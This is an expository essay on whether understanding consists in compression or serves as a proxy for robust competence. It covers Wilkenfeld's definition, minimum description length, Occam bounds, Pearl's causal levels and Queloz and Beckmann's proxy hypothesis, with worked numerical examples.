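# Compression, prediction and explanation as evidence of understanding

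## What it means to understand, to predict and to compress

To understand a subject is to grasp how its parts relate, which takes more than knowing facts about it. Philosophers, psychologists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about what understanding consists of, and it is hard to inspect directly. In practice, people judge it by asking for a short explanation, a forecast, the solution to an unfamiliar problem or an answer to a "what if" question.

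The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression* (2019), recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. The proof showed that a system of logical rules is sound, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. If the student had forgotten even a trivial step in the middle, he would have been lost. An experienced logician probably hasn't memorised the text and would word the proof differently each time. She remembers that it is an induction on the length of derivations and can work out the rest. In the exam, the two would hand in equally good answers. What other tasks would tell them apart, and why would those work when the written proof doesn't?

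*Understanding in mathematics* (Hamami and Morris, 2024) treats a proof as the execution of a plan. The plan is a tree of goals. The theorem is at the top, and each goal splits into smaller ones until every remaining goal needs only a single inference. To show that a relation is an equivalence relation, for example, one shows that it is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, and then infers the result. On this account, someone understands a proof when she can reconstruct the tree and reproduce the reasoning that led from each goal to its sub-goals. A student can recite a proof, or check that every line follows from earlier lines, without being able to reconstruct the tree or the reasoning behind it. An examiner might therefore test understanding better by removing a step, or changing one of the rules, and seeing what the student does next.

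### Knowledge, understanding and competence

Stephen Grimm, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), contrasts understanding with knowledge. Knowledge can be easy to get and isolated from other knowledge. A person can know that it is raining just by looking, yet may have no idea why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding usually takes more work, and the things understood are more connected. Learning more facts does not necessarily increase understanding. Wilkenfeld points out that students who have just crammed for a logic exam might recite more facts about the subject than their teacher could, including a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that the teacher never memorised.

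The philosopher Henk de Regt argued that a feeling of insight is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of conspiracy theorists, who have a strong feeling of insight but poor explanations.

Understanding also differs from robust competence, the ability to succeed reliably at tasks in a domain, including unfamiliar ones. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) defines competence by what an agent manages to do, and understanding by how the agent's mind is organised. In one of its examples, a novice driver knows the rule that one should pull over if the temperature gauge is in the red, while a mechanic knows how coolant circulates and how a faulty thermostat can block it, and can therefore work out which repair will help. Competence can also come from sources other than understanding. Achilles, another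 of the paper's examples, was formidable in battle largely because of his strength, speed and reflexes. Understanding can also exist without competence, since a retired surgeon with a tremor may understand an operation perfectly but be unfit to perform it.

On one widespread view, the mechanic has an inner model that the driver lacks, meaning an internal representation whose structure mirrors that of the domain. Psychologists call this a "mental model" and AI researchers call it a "world model". A marker, by contrast, is an observable performance that serves as evidence of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann list as markers principled explanation, accurate prediction, success on hard cases, handling of counterfactuals, and errors that follow a pattern.

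### What constitutes understanding and what is evidence for it

People who agree on every test result can still disagree about which system understands. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two invented systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP is a table of past observations. EQUATION computes the distance from the law d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the items right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air friction.

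Two imaginary scientists disagree about which system understands falling objects more deeply, and running the same test again would not settle their disagreement. Dr Benchmark thinks that performance is at least part of understanding, and picks LOOK-UP. Dr Decode thinks that performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and picks EQUATION because its internal structure captures how distance depends on time.

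A test on times that are not in the table might distinguish the two systems. LOOK-UP would have nothing to return, while EQUATION would give an answer about as good as its others. Someone who identifies understanding with performance can therefore still prefer EQUATION if they count performance on new cases as well as old ones. But one could imagine a table that covered every time anyone would ever ask about. The two systems would then differ only internally, so the dispute would remain.

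For most practical purposes, both scientists need a theory of evidence, Dr Decode because the relevant facts are inside the system and Dr Benchmark because no test contains all the tasks that matter. As Chen and colleagues observe, researchers who give a machine a set of reasoning problems want to use the score to draw a conclusion about reasoning in general.

### Prediction as compression

Accurate forecasts and short descriptions, two of the things people ask for as evidence of understanding, are closely related, and the relation is exact enough to use in calculations. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) repeats the physicist David MacKay's remark that compression and prediction are "two sides of the same coin".

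Any regularity in a sequence makes it possible to compress it, that is, to describe it more briefly. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald (2004) compares three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, so it can be compressed, but less than the first.

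Most sequences have no regularity that a code could use to shorten them. There are 2ⁿ binary sequences of length n but far fewer short descriptions, so at most a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the sequences can be shortened by more than k bits. Grünwald calculates that the chance of saving more than 20 bits on a sequence of coin tosses is below one in a million. A code that gives some sequences short descriptions must therefore give others longer ones. It is best to give the short descriptions to the sequences that are likely to occur, so choosing a good code requires predicting which sequences those are.

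Surprisal links prediction to compression. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. An event with probability ½ has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability ⅛ has 3 bits, and a certain event has 0 bits. Every probability distribution has a code whose codeword lengths equal these surprisals, up to rounding, and every code corresponds to a distribution in the same way. If the data follow the distribution, no other code is shorter on average.

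Take 1,000 binary digits in which each digit repeats the previous one 90% of the time. Written out raw, they occupy 1,000 bits. A predictor that gives a repeat probability 0.9 incurs −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 bits when the digit repeats and −log₂ 0.1 = 3.32 bits when it changes. With 900 repeats and 100 changes the total is 900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.32, or about 469 bits. (The first digit has no predecessor and costs a full bit, which makes no real difference.)

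No code can use 0.152 of a bit for a single digit, so arithmetic coding encodes the whole sequence together. Its output is approximately as long as the sum of the surprisals, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains for text.

Code length is a stricter measure than the percentage of correct guesses. Suppose a second predictor gives a repeat probability 0.99. Like the first predictor, it always guesses "repeat", so it is right just as often. But it is overconfident, so each change takes 6.64 bits to encode and the total rises to about 677 bits.

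Any compressor can also work as a predictor. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), by Delétang and colleagues, describes a method that appends each possible next symbol to the data, measures how much longer the compressed file becomes, and assigns higher probabilities to symbols that add less length. If a 0 adds one bit and a 1 adds three, their weights are 2⁻¹ and 2⁻³. Rescaling these weights to sum to one gives probabilities of 80% and 20%.

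### The two-part code

The figure of 469 bits does not include the bits needed to describe the predictor, which the receiver must have to recover the digits. A two-part code counts the bits for both a model M and the data D given that model, so its total length is L(M) + L(D|M). The second term is the sum of surprisals.

If the rule about repeats takes 20 bits to state (an arbitrary figure), the total for the 1,000 digits is 489 bits. A "model" that simply lists the digits leaves no surprise, so L(D|M) is zero, but L(M) is 1,000 bits, and the total is no shorter than the original data. If another 1,000 digits arrive from the same source, the rule encodes them in a further 469 bits. The list doesn't help with the new digits, so they take the full 1,000. The student with the memorised proof is in much the same position, because he can reproduce what he has stored perfectly but does no better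 than a beginner on anything else.

In 1978 the statistician Jorma Rissanen turned this accounting into a method, the principle of minimum description length (MDL). In its two-part version, one prefers the model with the smallest total. In broad terms, according to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019), the best explanation of some data is the shortest description of them. For example, one can compress a table of falling objects by stating the coefficients of a quadratic law, the heights, and the small deviations of the measured times from the law.

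The first term, L(M), is meant to prevent overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of past data so closely that predictions of new data get worse. For any n points with different x-values, a polynomial of degree n − 1 or less passes through all of them. It fits perfectly but usually predicts the next batch of points very badly. A two-part code must include the polynomial's many coefficients, so a simpler curve with small errors typically gives a shorter total code.

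One objection to MDL is that description length depends on the code, so a change of code could make a complicated model look simple. Grünwald concedes that this is a real problem for the two-part version. Later versions, which he calls refined MDL, replace the freely chosen code for models with one that the theory determines. Another objection is that the world is complicated and there is no reason to expect simple models to be true. Grünwald replies that MDL is a strategy, not a claim that simple models are true. If the true curve is exponential and the available models are all polynomials, MDL will select a low degree when there are few data and higher degrees as data accumulate, getting closer to the true curve.

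The theoretical limit of compression is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given sequence and then halts. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the sequence. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every sequence, so practical versions of the minimum description length (MDL) principle use more restricted codes.

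### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

The predictor so far has only observed, which deals with the first of three levels of question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes. The first level is about what to expect given what one has observed, such as whether an engine is hot if its gauge is in the red. The second is about interventions, which are changes that someone imposes on one variable from outside. Pushing the needle back by hand will not cool the engine, but replacing the thermostat might. Pearl writes the first kind of quantity as P(y | x) and the second as P(y | do(x)). The third level is about counterfactuals, or what would have happened had something been different, such as whether an engine that overheated this morning would have done so with a new thermostat.

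An answer at one level does not settle the next. The 1,000 digits could have come from either of two machines. The first copies the last digit on the tape but inverts it 10% of the time. The second ignores the tape and prints the position of a hidden switch, which changes 10% of the time. Their outputs have identical statistics, and the best predictor encodes 1,000 digits from either in 469 bits. But if someone changes the latest digit on the tape from 0 to 1, the copying machine will probably print a 1 next, while the machine with the switch will probably print a 0. Nobody could have learned of this difference from the undisturbed tape, however long it was.

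Two machines can also respond identically to an altered tape and still differ in what would have happened if an earlier digit had been different. A third machine copies the last digit 80% of the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin. It too repeats 90% of the time, and it responds to an altered tape exactly as the first machine does. Suppose each machine has just followed a 0 with a 1. The first must have inverted the 0, so if the 0 had been a 1, it would have produced a 0. The third must have tossed the coin, so it would still have produced a 1.

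According to the philosopher James Woodward, whose view Chen and colleagues summarise, seeing how things are connected means being able to answer questions about how they would be if something were different. If he is right, a predictor can compress everything it observes into the shortest possible code and still lack part of what understanding requires.

### How much a marker counts for

A marker is evidence of an inner model to the extent that it is more common among those who have the model than among those who lack it. The ratio of the two frequencies is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds that someone has the model by this ratio gives the odds after observing the marker.

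Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of people with an inner model of a subject can explain it concisely, and 30% of people without one can too. The ratio is 3, so an examiner who began with even odds and hears such an explanation should now put the chance that the candidate has the model at 75%. If 80% of people without the model could produce the explanation, the ratio would be only 1.125 and the chance would be 53%. The explanation is weaker evidence in the second case only because more people can produce it without the model.

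If a theorem is announced before an exam, a student who memorised its proof is nearly as likely to write it correctly as one who can rebuild it. A correct proof therefore barely changes the odds that the student understands it. Repairing a proof with a missing step is a better test because few students who only memorised the proof can do it.

Failure can also be informative. With the first set of numbers, failing to give the explanation lowers the chance that a candidate has the model from 50% to 12.5%. The starting odds also matter. If only one candidate in ten has the model, the same success raises the chance from 10% to only 25%. Two markers with a ratio of 3 each combine to give a ratio of 9 only if people without the model do not tend to pass both for the same reason. For example, someone who has memorized a textbook may recite both its summary and its worked examples.

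The frequency of the markers among those without the mental model is harder to find out, and it applies only to a particular population. Queloz and Beckmann defend their markers by arguing that they are difficult, "at least for human agents", to display consistently without a mental model. Chen and colleagues discuss the bar exam, which licensing bodies treat as good evidence of legal understanding in law students. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, scored within the top 10%, but it had no experience of legal practice and might not have had the ability to generalise that the exam tests in people. A human candidate with a limited memory and a few months to prepare has few ways to pass without learning some law. How many ways a machine has must be studied separately, because pass rates among law students are not evidence about machines.

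## The view that understanding is compression

Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that to understand a subject is to compress information about it. On this view, the logician's understanding of the soundness proof consists of her short version and her ability to expand it, so these are more than signs that she understands. The view would explain why people ask for concise explanations, and there is a mathematical reason to expect that someone who has compressed a subject will also cope with new cases.

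### From unified laws to short programs

In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974), the philosopher Michael Friedman asked how scientific explanations make the world more comprehensible. He rejected the view that they do so by letting us predict events, because someone can predict a storm from a barometer without understanding why the storm occurs. He also rejected the view that they do so by relating unfamiliar things to familiar ones. Most people are familiar with refrigerators but don't understand them, and physicists often explain familiar things, such as the reflection of light, using much less familiar ones, such as electromagnetic waves.

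Friedman's own answer was that science reduces the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. Physicists once had separate laws for how the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas vary together, how fast gases diffuse and how much heat they absorb. All three follow from the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. The same laws yield Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's law of free fall. If the kinetic theory had accounted for only one of the gas laws, Friedman argued, physicists would have replaced one brute fact with another.

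It is hard to say what counts as one fact. Joining four laws with "and" produces a single sentence, but nobody understands more by doing so. Friedman proposed counting a sentence as several if people could have separate grounds for accepting its parts. This ran into technical difficulties. *Explanatory Unification* (Kitcher, 1981) developed an alternative that counts patterns of argument instead of facts, which Kitcher restated in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure* (1989). A pattern is an outline with blanks, such as "organisms with two copies of gene variant A develop trait T", plus instructions for filling the blanks. The best set of explanations draws many conclusions from few patterns. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning they restrict what can go in the blanks, because otherwise the single pattern "P, therefore P" would explain everything.

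Computer scientists reached a similar idea by measuring theories in bits. Ray Solomonoff wrote hypotheses as programs, gave each a probability that depended on its length, and held that the shortest had the highest predictive value, according to Information Philosopher's page *Gregory Chaitin*. Chaitin (2002) defends the thesis that "comprehension is compression" in *On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity, complexity*. He treats a scientific theory as a program that calculates observations, and the smaller the program, the better the theory. In *The Limits of Reason*, Chaitin argues that a theory as long as its data is worthless, because a program of that length can print any data, even random data. He traces the point to Leibniz, who wrote in 1686 that whatever follows an extremely complex rule passes for irregular.

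The Bactra Review's *The Computational Beauty of Nature* objects that Chaitin's notion of a description is too restricted for science. A long series of coin tosses almost certainly has no short program that generates it, but most scientists would want no more description than "a fair coin". A two-part code partly solves this problem by separating the regularity from the accidents.

Machine learning researchers also took up the idea. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a machine whenever it finds a way to compress its past observations further, and Marcus Hutter set up a prize in 2006 for compressing an extract from Wikipedia. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 lecture that to compress two datasets together well, a machine must use the patterns they share.

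### The definition, clause by clause

Wilkenfeld defines understanding as compression by comparing two people. In a given context, one person understands an object better than another to the extent that she has an accurate representation of it with a shorter description, and a process that can generate more information of a useful kind about the object from that representation. The object can be anything, including a proof, a person or an event.

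The representation is what she stores, and the process is how she expands it. She needs both. A logician would be stuck if she forgot the rules of her system, or if she remembered them but forgot how to do a proof by induction. The definition improves on the slogan by requiring both, because Chaitin deliberately ignores how long a program takes to run. A theory could be very short but take a million years to expand, and it would then be useless to anyone trying to understand something.

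For Wilkenfeld, the information must be of a kind that matters in the context. Someone who can list the fonts in a logic textbook has, in a sense, information about logic, but it doesn't matter to an examiner. Information of the right kind counts even if nobody needs it at the moment. The person must also have some ability to tell which information is relevant. Standards change with the context, so a person may understand logic well enough to pass a course but not well enough to run a logic programme.

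He is less committed to the clause about accuracy. Philosophers disagree about whether chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly release, understood combustion, and he would drop the clause if the arguments supported saying that they did. The account would still need some limit on falsehood, because every statement follows from a contradiction in classical logic. Without a limit, someone could generate unlimited information by storing a single contradiction.

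Finally, the description must be short. Wilkenfeld measures its length with a two-part code, which consists of a model, in the form of a general hypothesis, and the details. For the soundness proof, the hypothesis is that the proof is an induction on the length of derivations, and the details are the rules of the system and the meanings of its symbols. To reconstruct the proof, the logician assumes that every derivation of fewer than n steps has a conclusion that is true whenever its assumptions are, and then considers a derivation of n steps. The last step must apply one of the rules, so she checks them one at a time. Suppose it infers A from "A and B". By the induction hypothesis, "A and B" is true whenever the assumptions are, so A is too. She checks the other rules in much the same way. If the system has twelve rules, she has to store one outline and the twelve rules, while a student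 who memorised the text has to store every line of all twelve cases.

Wilkenfeld's other main example is supply and demand, which Adam Smith made famous in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Someone who remembers a few principles, and little else about how society is organised, can predict that oil prices will rise when a hurricane hits the Gulf Coast, because the storm halts some production while people want about as much oil as before. Most of Smith's ideas had been around for years, so his contribution was largely a better description of things people already knew. The example also shows why the process matters, since two people can hold the same principles and differ in how far they can follow them. Smith foresaw that his principles would lead to monopolies, and Wilkenfeld remarks that politicians who admire Smith tend to overlook this.

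The definition has the advantage of covering subjects in which causes play little or no part. People understand theorems, for example, though nothing causes a theorem to be true. Even in history, someone can learn a lot about an event from its effects. Wilkenfeld had forgotten who Archduke Ferdinand was, but remembered that his assassination set off the First World War. He correctly inferred that Ferdinand must have been important and that the killers were probably foreign.

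### Is compression essential?

Compression might often accompany understanding without constituting it. Wilkenfeld argues that it does constitute understanding, partly because human memory is limited. Heat is the motion of an enormous number of molecules, and a person's understanding of heat has to fit in their head, so it must be simpler than heat itself. This is true, but it shows only that anyone who understands heat leaves out a great deal, since a muddled, half-remembered version of the theory would also fit in a head.

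He has a better argument in reply to a commentator who suggested that "useful knowledge" would work just as well as compression. Someone who can produce wholly new proofs from a theory surely understands it better than someone who can derive only one new consequence, so understanding depends on how much a person can derive relative to what she has to store. I think this argument gives more support to the importance of deriving a lot than to the importance of storing little. Suppose two logicians can produce exactly the same proofs, equally quickly, but one of them relies on an outline twice as long. By his definition, the one with the longer outline understands less, but it isn't obvious that she does.

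Morales Carbonell (2023), in *Compressing Graphs*, offers a variant that puts less weight on brevity. He models what a person understands as a graph, a set of points joined by lines that can stand for causal, logical or spatial relations. One way to compress a graph is to store a rough summary and a list of corrections. For example, "these four points are all joined to each other, except for two pairs" replaces a list of four separate lines. This is a two-part code, with the summary as the hypothesis. But a shorter representation can be harder to use. A table that records whether each pair of points is connected takes more space than a list of each point's neighbours, but makes it easier to check a given pair. Morales Carbonell concludes that whether compression improves performance depends on such trade-offs.

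### Why a short model should go on working

A list of past cases doesn't help with new ones. Wilkenfeld argues that a short rule that fits the past should do better because compression guards against overfitting. A theorem from the 1980s makes it possible to calculate how much brevity helps.

Leslie Valiant had introduced a theory of learning in which a learner sees random examples and has to find a rule that will usually be right about further ones. *Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987) applied this theory to short hypotheses. *Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes* (Ngo, 2011) sets out the proof, which takes only a few steps. Suppose a hypothesis is bad, meaning that it is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that it is right about all of m independent examples is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−εm). With many examples, any particular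 bad hypothesis is therefore very unlikely to fit them all by chance. But a learner chooses among many hypotheses, and the more there are, the more likely it is that at least one bad one fits. There are at most 2ᴸ hypotheses of L bits, so the chance that any bad one among them fits all the examples is at most 2ᴸ × exp(−εm).

Setting this chance equal to d and solving for ε gives what I will call the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − d, a hypothesis of L bits that fits all m examples has an error rate of at most

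(L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / m.

With 1,000 examples and d = 0.05, a hypothesis of 100 bits that fits them all has an error rate of at most about 7%, and one of 500 bits at most about 35%. A table that stores each example in 10 bits takes up 10,000 bits. The formula then gives 693%, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

More data lower the bound only if the hypothesis grows more slowly than the data. If the hypothesis takes 10√m bits for m examples, 1,000 examples need 316 bits and the bound is 22%, while 100,000 examples need about 3,160 bits and the bound is 2.2%. A table grows in proportion to the data, so its bound never improves. The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* makes the same point, that a hypothesis loses predictive power as its length approaches that of the data.

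The bound doesn't show that the world is simple. If the examples were 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers had been decided by coin tosses, the chance that some 100-bit hypothesis would fit them all would be at most 2¹⁰⁰/2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 2⁻⁹⁰⁰, so the learner would almost certainly fail to find one. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* makes a similar point, that such theories are unlikely to settle whether the world is simple but may help explain why a preference for simplicity is useful.

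The proof uses only the number of hypotheses, so it does not depend on simplicity in any deep sense. A learner who picked any 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses in advance, however long and strange, would get the same guarantee. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes a long-running debate about whether scientists have any justification for preferring simple theories. The bound justifies keeping to a small set of hypotheses chosen beforehand, but it gives no reason to fill that set with the ones people find simple.

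The guarantee covers only new cases from the same source as the old ones. If someone learns a rule from 1,000 randomly chosen winter days, it will probably work on most other winter days, but the bound does not apply to summer. It also does not apply if someone interferes with the source. For example, the same short rule predicts the digits from the copying machine and the machine with the hidden switch equally well until someone alters the tape. And because the bound limits the average error, a rule with a 7% error rate could be wrong about every rare case. Compression therefore gives a reason to expect success on new cases of a familiar kind, which is only part of robust competence.

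### The choice of language and the search for the shortest description

Description length depends on the language, and in a suitable language even the 10,000-bit table could have a one-bit name. Chaitin admits that his theory assumes the choice of language is not too important, and calls that assumption "debatable". The proof of the Occam bound works in any language that the learner fixes before seeing the examples, because no language has more than 2ᴸ descriptions of L bits. Inventing a short name for the table afterwards doesn't improve the bound. *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, by Li, Tromp and Vitányi, also gives a version of the theorem, based on Kolmogorov complexity, that doesn't depend on how the learner represents hypotheses.

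The problem is more serious for the definition of understanding. Wilkenfeld replies that the choice of language matters little if the language is expressive enough and the data are rich enough. Changing the language lengthens a description by at most about the length of a program that translates one language into the other. A 5,000-bit translator makes almost no difference to a description of several million bits, but it could easily be longer than everything a logician stores about a proof. She can refer to induction in one word, while a beginner would need it spelled out. The definition doesn't specify whose language to use when comparing the two.

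The shortest description is uncomputable in general and often impossible to recognise. Chaitin calls a program "elegant" if no shorter program in the same language produces the same output. Suppose a 10,000-bit program can list all the theorems of some mathematical theory, and all of them are true. One could add a 1,000-bit routine that searches the list for the first theorem stating that some program longer than 11,000 bits is elegant, and then runs that program. The combined program would be 11,000 bits long and produce the same output as the longer, elegant program. This contradicts the definition of elegance, so the theory cannot prove that any program of more than 11,000 bits is elegant. The astrophysicist John Barrow concluded that physicists who had found the simplest possible theory of everything could never be sure that they had.

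The view that understanding is compression depends little on finding the shortest possible description. Wilkenfeld's definition only compares people, and we can tell that one description is shorter than another without knowing the shortest possible one. The Occam bound applies to any hypothesis of L bits that fits the data, even if a shorter one exists, and Blumer and colleagues required only a hypothesis that is nearly as short as possible.

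### Objections and replies

Wilkenfeld considers several apparent counterexamples to the view that understanding is compression. One concerns people with excellent memories, who have less need to compress. It would be odd if that stopped them from understanding. He replies that a person can store the same thing both compressed and uncompressed. He knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart, and he also knows that multiplication is repeated addition, from which he could rebuild the table. This reply succeeds because the definition only requires a person to have a short representation that she can expand, whatever else she remembers. Repeated addition also gives the answer to 13 × 17, which isn't in the table.

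Some scientists can't get results without a computer. Wilkenfeld replies that they usually know what kind of result to expect and understand the theory well enough to set up the calculation. They can also remember the results. The astrophysicist Saul Perlmutter, for example, understands a certain type of supernova largely because he remembers calculations that he could not repeat unaided. Someone who knows only which button to press has none of these abilities. I find this reply convincing too. It fits how people judge such cases, since nobody thinks a physicist stops understanding her subject when her computer stops working.

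Single causal facts are harder for this view to explain. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter knows that he was late because his meeting ran long. She seems to understand why he was late, but she has nothing to expand. He answers that the definition only ranks people by how well they understand. His wife has been stuck in meetings herself and can infer what probably delayed this one and how he felt about it, so she understands his lateness better. The ranking is right, but it doesn't explain why the daughter understands at all. Wilkenfeld thinks that whether we say someone "understands", without comparing her to anyone, depends on the standards of the context. That may be so, but the daughter meets the standard by knowing a cause, and compression seems to have nothing to do with it.

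Some compression is useless for understanding. A person could shorten a proof by noticing that certain strings of symbols repeat, as a zip program does, and learn nothing about why the proof works. Wilkenfeld agrees, but says that his definition is about persons, who would hardly ever store a proof this way. He adds that people who do rely on surface patterns often understand something. For example, knowing that the next patch of paint is probably blue can be critical to understanding Picasso's *The Old Guitarist*. This reply only partly succeeds, because it rests on a fact about human memory and leaves open whether a machine that does store proofs as strings understands them. Wilkenfeld could have said instead that a rule about repeated symbols yields only the text of the proof, whereas an examiner also wants to know what would happen if one of the logical rules changed. But then the requirement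 of usefulness, rather than brevity, would exclude the bad cases.

The hardest case for the definition involves 22 data points scattered around a quadratic curve. Wilkenfeld concedes that a tenth-degree polynomial could be a shorter description of them than the quadratic plus the exact error at each point. If each coefficient takes 16 bits and the tenth-degree polynomial fits perfectly, its eight extra coefficients add 128 bits, so it is shorter only if the quadratic's errors take more than about 6 bits each. But even when it is shorter, it will probably predict new points badly.

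Wilkenfeld accepts that the polynomial gives more understanding to someone who wants to understand only these 22 points. He says the quadratic is better for understanding their place in the wider world, because it generates more accurate information about future data. This is the least convincing of his replies. Most people would say that someone who knows the quadratic and the errors understands even the 22 points better, because the quadratic is closer to what produced them. And if the quadratic is better because of future data, then a short description is valuable mainly as a means of getting new cases right.

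## The view that the markers stand in for robust competence

If short descriptions are valuable mainly because they help with new cases, an account of understanding could start with those cases instead. Queloz and Beckmann first ask what people use the concept of understanding for, and then what understanding is. They answer that the concept helps people find others with robust competence, who will succeed even at unfamiliar tasks.

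### Why a track record is not enough

People rely on pilots, doctors and mechanics, and need a way to tell which of them will do the job well. Following someone's performance for long enough to judge it takes a lot of work. Observers also see only a small part of it, mostly under routine conditions, where a brittle skill looks just like a robust one.

Suppose an otherwise excellent doctor misdiagnoses every case of a disease that affects one patient in 500. If someone checks her last 200 patients, there is a 67% chance that none had the disease, and then her record will look perfect. A colleague could find the gap in a minute by asking how she would tell this disease from a more common one with the same symptoms.

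Queloz and Beckmann's Proxy Hypothesis argues that the concept of understanding developed because people needed a quick way to identify robust competence. Someone with an inner model can work out what to do in situations she has never met, so having a model is a good sign of such competence. Testing for a model is also much quicker than testing for the competence itself, since it can be done by asking for the principle behind something, posing a "what if" question or setting a hard problem. People use the results, along with track records where they wish, to decide whom to trust and whom to learn from. Other concepts help to find people whose competence has a different source, such as strength when someone needs help moving heavy furniture.

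However, an inner model is no easier to see than future success, so the observer has to infer the model from the marker and then competence from the model. Suppose that half of all mechanics have an inner model of engines, and that a concise explanation raises the chance that a mechanic has one to 75%. Assume also that the explanation matters only as evidence of a model. If 90% of mechanics with a model can repair an unfamiliar fault but only 20% of the others can, the explanation raises the chance of a successful repair from 55% to 72.5%. If 70% of the others can repair it too, perhaps by replacing parts until the engine works, the chance rises only from 80% to 85%. The marker is therefore most useful as a proxy for competence when having a model makes a large difference to success.

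Some of the tests are also performances. A mechanic who solves a hard problem in an interview adds an unusually informative success to her track record. Supposing that she has an inner model gives us a further reason to generalise from that success. If she can predict the effects of a blocked thermostat because she knows how coolant circulates, the same knowledge should help her with a leaking hose.

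### Informants, explainers and problem-solvers

The method comes partly from the philosopher Edward Craig, who asked in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) why people would need a concept of knowledge. He answered that they need it to pick out good informants. Anyone who has looked out of the window can be a good informant about the weather, but someone with a difficult problem needs more than that kind of informant. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski observed in 2001 that we then consult a person who understands the subject, because such a person is likely to solve problems reliably. Michael Hannon proposed in 2019 that the purpose of the concept of understanding is to flag good explainers.

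Queloz and Beckmann reverse Hannon's proposal. They think that looking for good explainers is one way to find people with robust competence, and that explanations then help to spread it. Their view fits better with students' frequent complaint that a professor understands the subject but can't explain it, which would be odd if the concept of understanding were simply a label for good explainers. Hannon could reply that a concept may serve a purpose without serving it in every case.

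The proposals also differ about whom people should credit with understanding. If the concept of understanding is for identifying good explainers, people should attribute understanding mainly to those who would give good advice. If it is for identifying competent people, they should attribute understanding at least as readily to those who could do the job themselves.

*Depth and deference* (Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, 2015) reports four online experiments. In one, 99 people read about Edward, a student who learns in stages why the dinosaurs died out. At first he has never heard that an asteroid was involved. The next day he can say that an asteroid caused the extinction, but not how. Later he learns that debris from the impact blocked the sunlight and stopped plants from growing normally. Finally he can explain the whole mechanism, including why other asteroids did not have the same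 effect. After each stage, half the participants rated whether Edward knew why the dinosaurs died out, and the other half rated whether he understood why. Both ratings rose at every stage, but once he could name the cause, people were less willing to say that he understood than that he knew.

Two further experiments connected such ratings with trust. Participants read about eight people who accidentally pressed some keys and made an X appear on a computer screen. Some knew almost nothing about computers, and one had mastered everything from the software to the underlying physics. Among 65 participants, willingness to consult a person about a technical computer problem correlated more closely with ratings of his understanding (0.74) than with ratings of his knowledge (0.68). For the simple question of how to make an X appear, the two correlations were almost identical. In the last experiment,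 47 participants judged separately whether each person could solve a computer problem and whether he would be a good person to consult about it. Ratings of understanding correlated at 0.73 with solving and 0.72 with advising, while ratings of knowledge correlated at 0.62 with each.

When people attribute understanding to someone, they seem to consider how many follow-up questions that person could answer. They also trust the person about as much to act as to advise, which fits the Proxy Hypothesis slightly better than Hannon's view. This is weak evidence, because most people probably assume that anyone who can solve a problem can also advise on it. The researchers excluded about half the people who began the last two experiments, for reasons such as not finishing or failing a comprehension question. Wilkenfeld and colleagues also point out that a correlation doesn't show what a concept is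 for.

The participants were told how much each character knew, whereas in real life they would have had to find out. The experiments also didn't test whether the participants' trust was justified. A physicist who can explain how a transistor works may be unable to help with a frozen laptop.

### Compression as a shadow

According to Queloz and Beckmann, a system understands a domain if it has an inner model that captures the domain's structure and makes data about it easier to predict and compress. In one of their examples, someone has to report every hour whether it is raining or dry, which takes 24 bits a day. She then discovers that each cold front brings six hours of rain. On a day with a front, she can send just the hour when the rain starts, which takes about 5 bits, plus a correction if the rain stops early or late.

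Someone who has a model of the data can send a shorter message because the model makes the rest predictable. Queloz and Beckmann therefore call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding. They distinguish three things that the slogan "comprehension is compression" treats as one: the model, the shorter message it makes possible, and the degree to which the model itself is compressed.

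They describe the formation of an inner model as an attempt to minimise

L(D|M) + λL(M).

This is the two-part code with a weight, λ, on the length of the model. It becomes the minimum description length principle when λ = 1. They suggest that a physicist looking for a unifying law may have reason to set λ high, since a larger λ favours simpler models, and that an ethnographer interested in the details of one culture may have reason to set it lower.

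Ideally, D would consist of future data, because people want a model that will work tomorrow. But only past data are available, so people have to minimise the formula for those and hope that the result carries over. In *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences*, Khalifa, Islam and colleagues (2022), who include Wilkenfeld, mention critics' objection that compression accounts only for the past. They believe, without arguing the point, that Wilkenfeld's definition escapes this objection because it requires the compressed information to be useful. Putting future data into the formula makes the aim explicit but doesn't help anyone calculate the answer.

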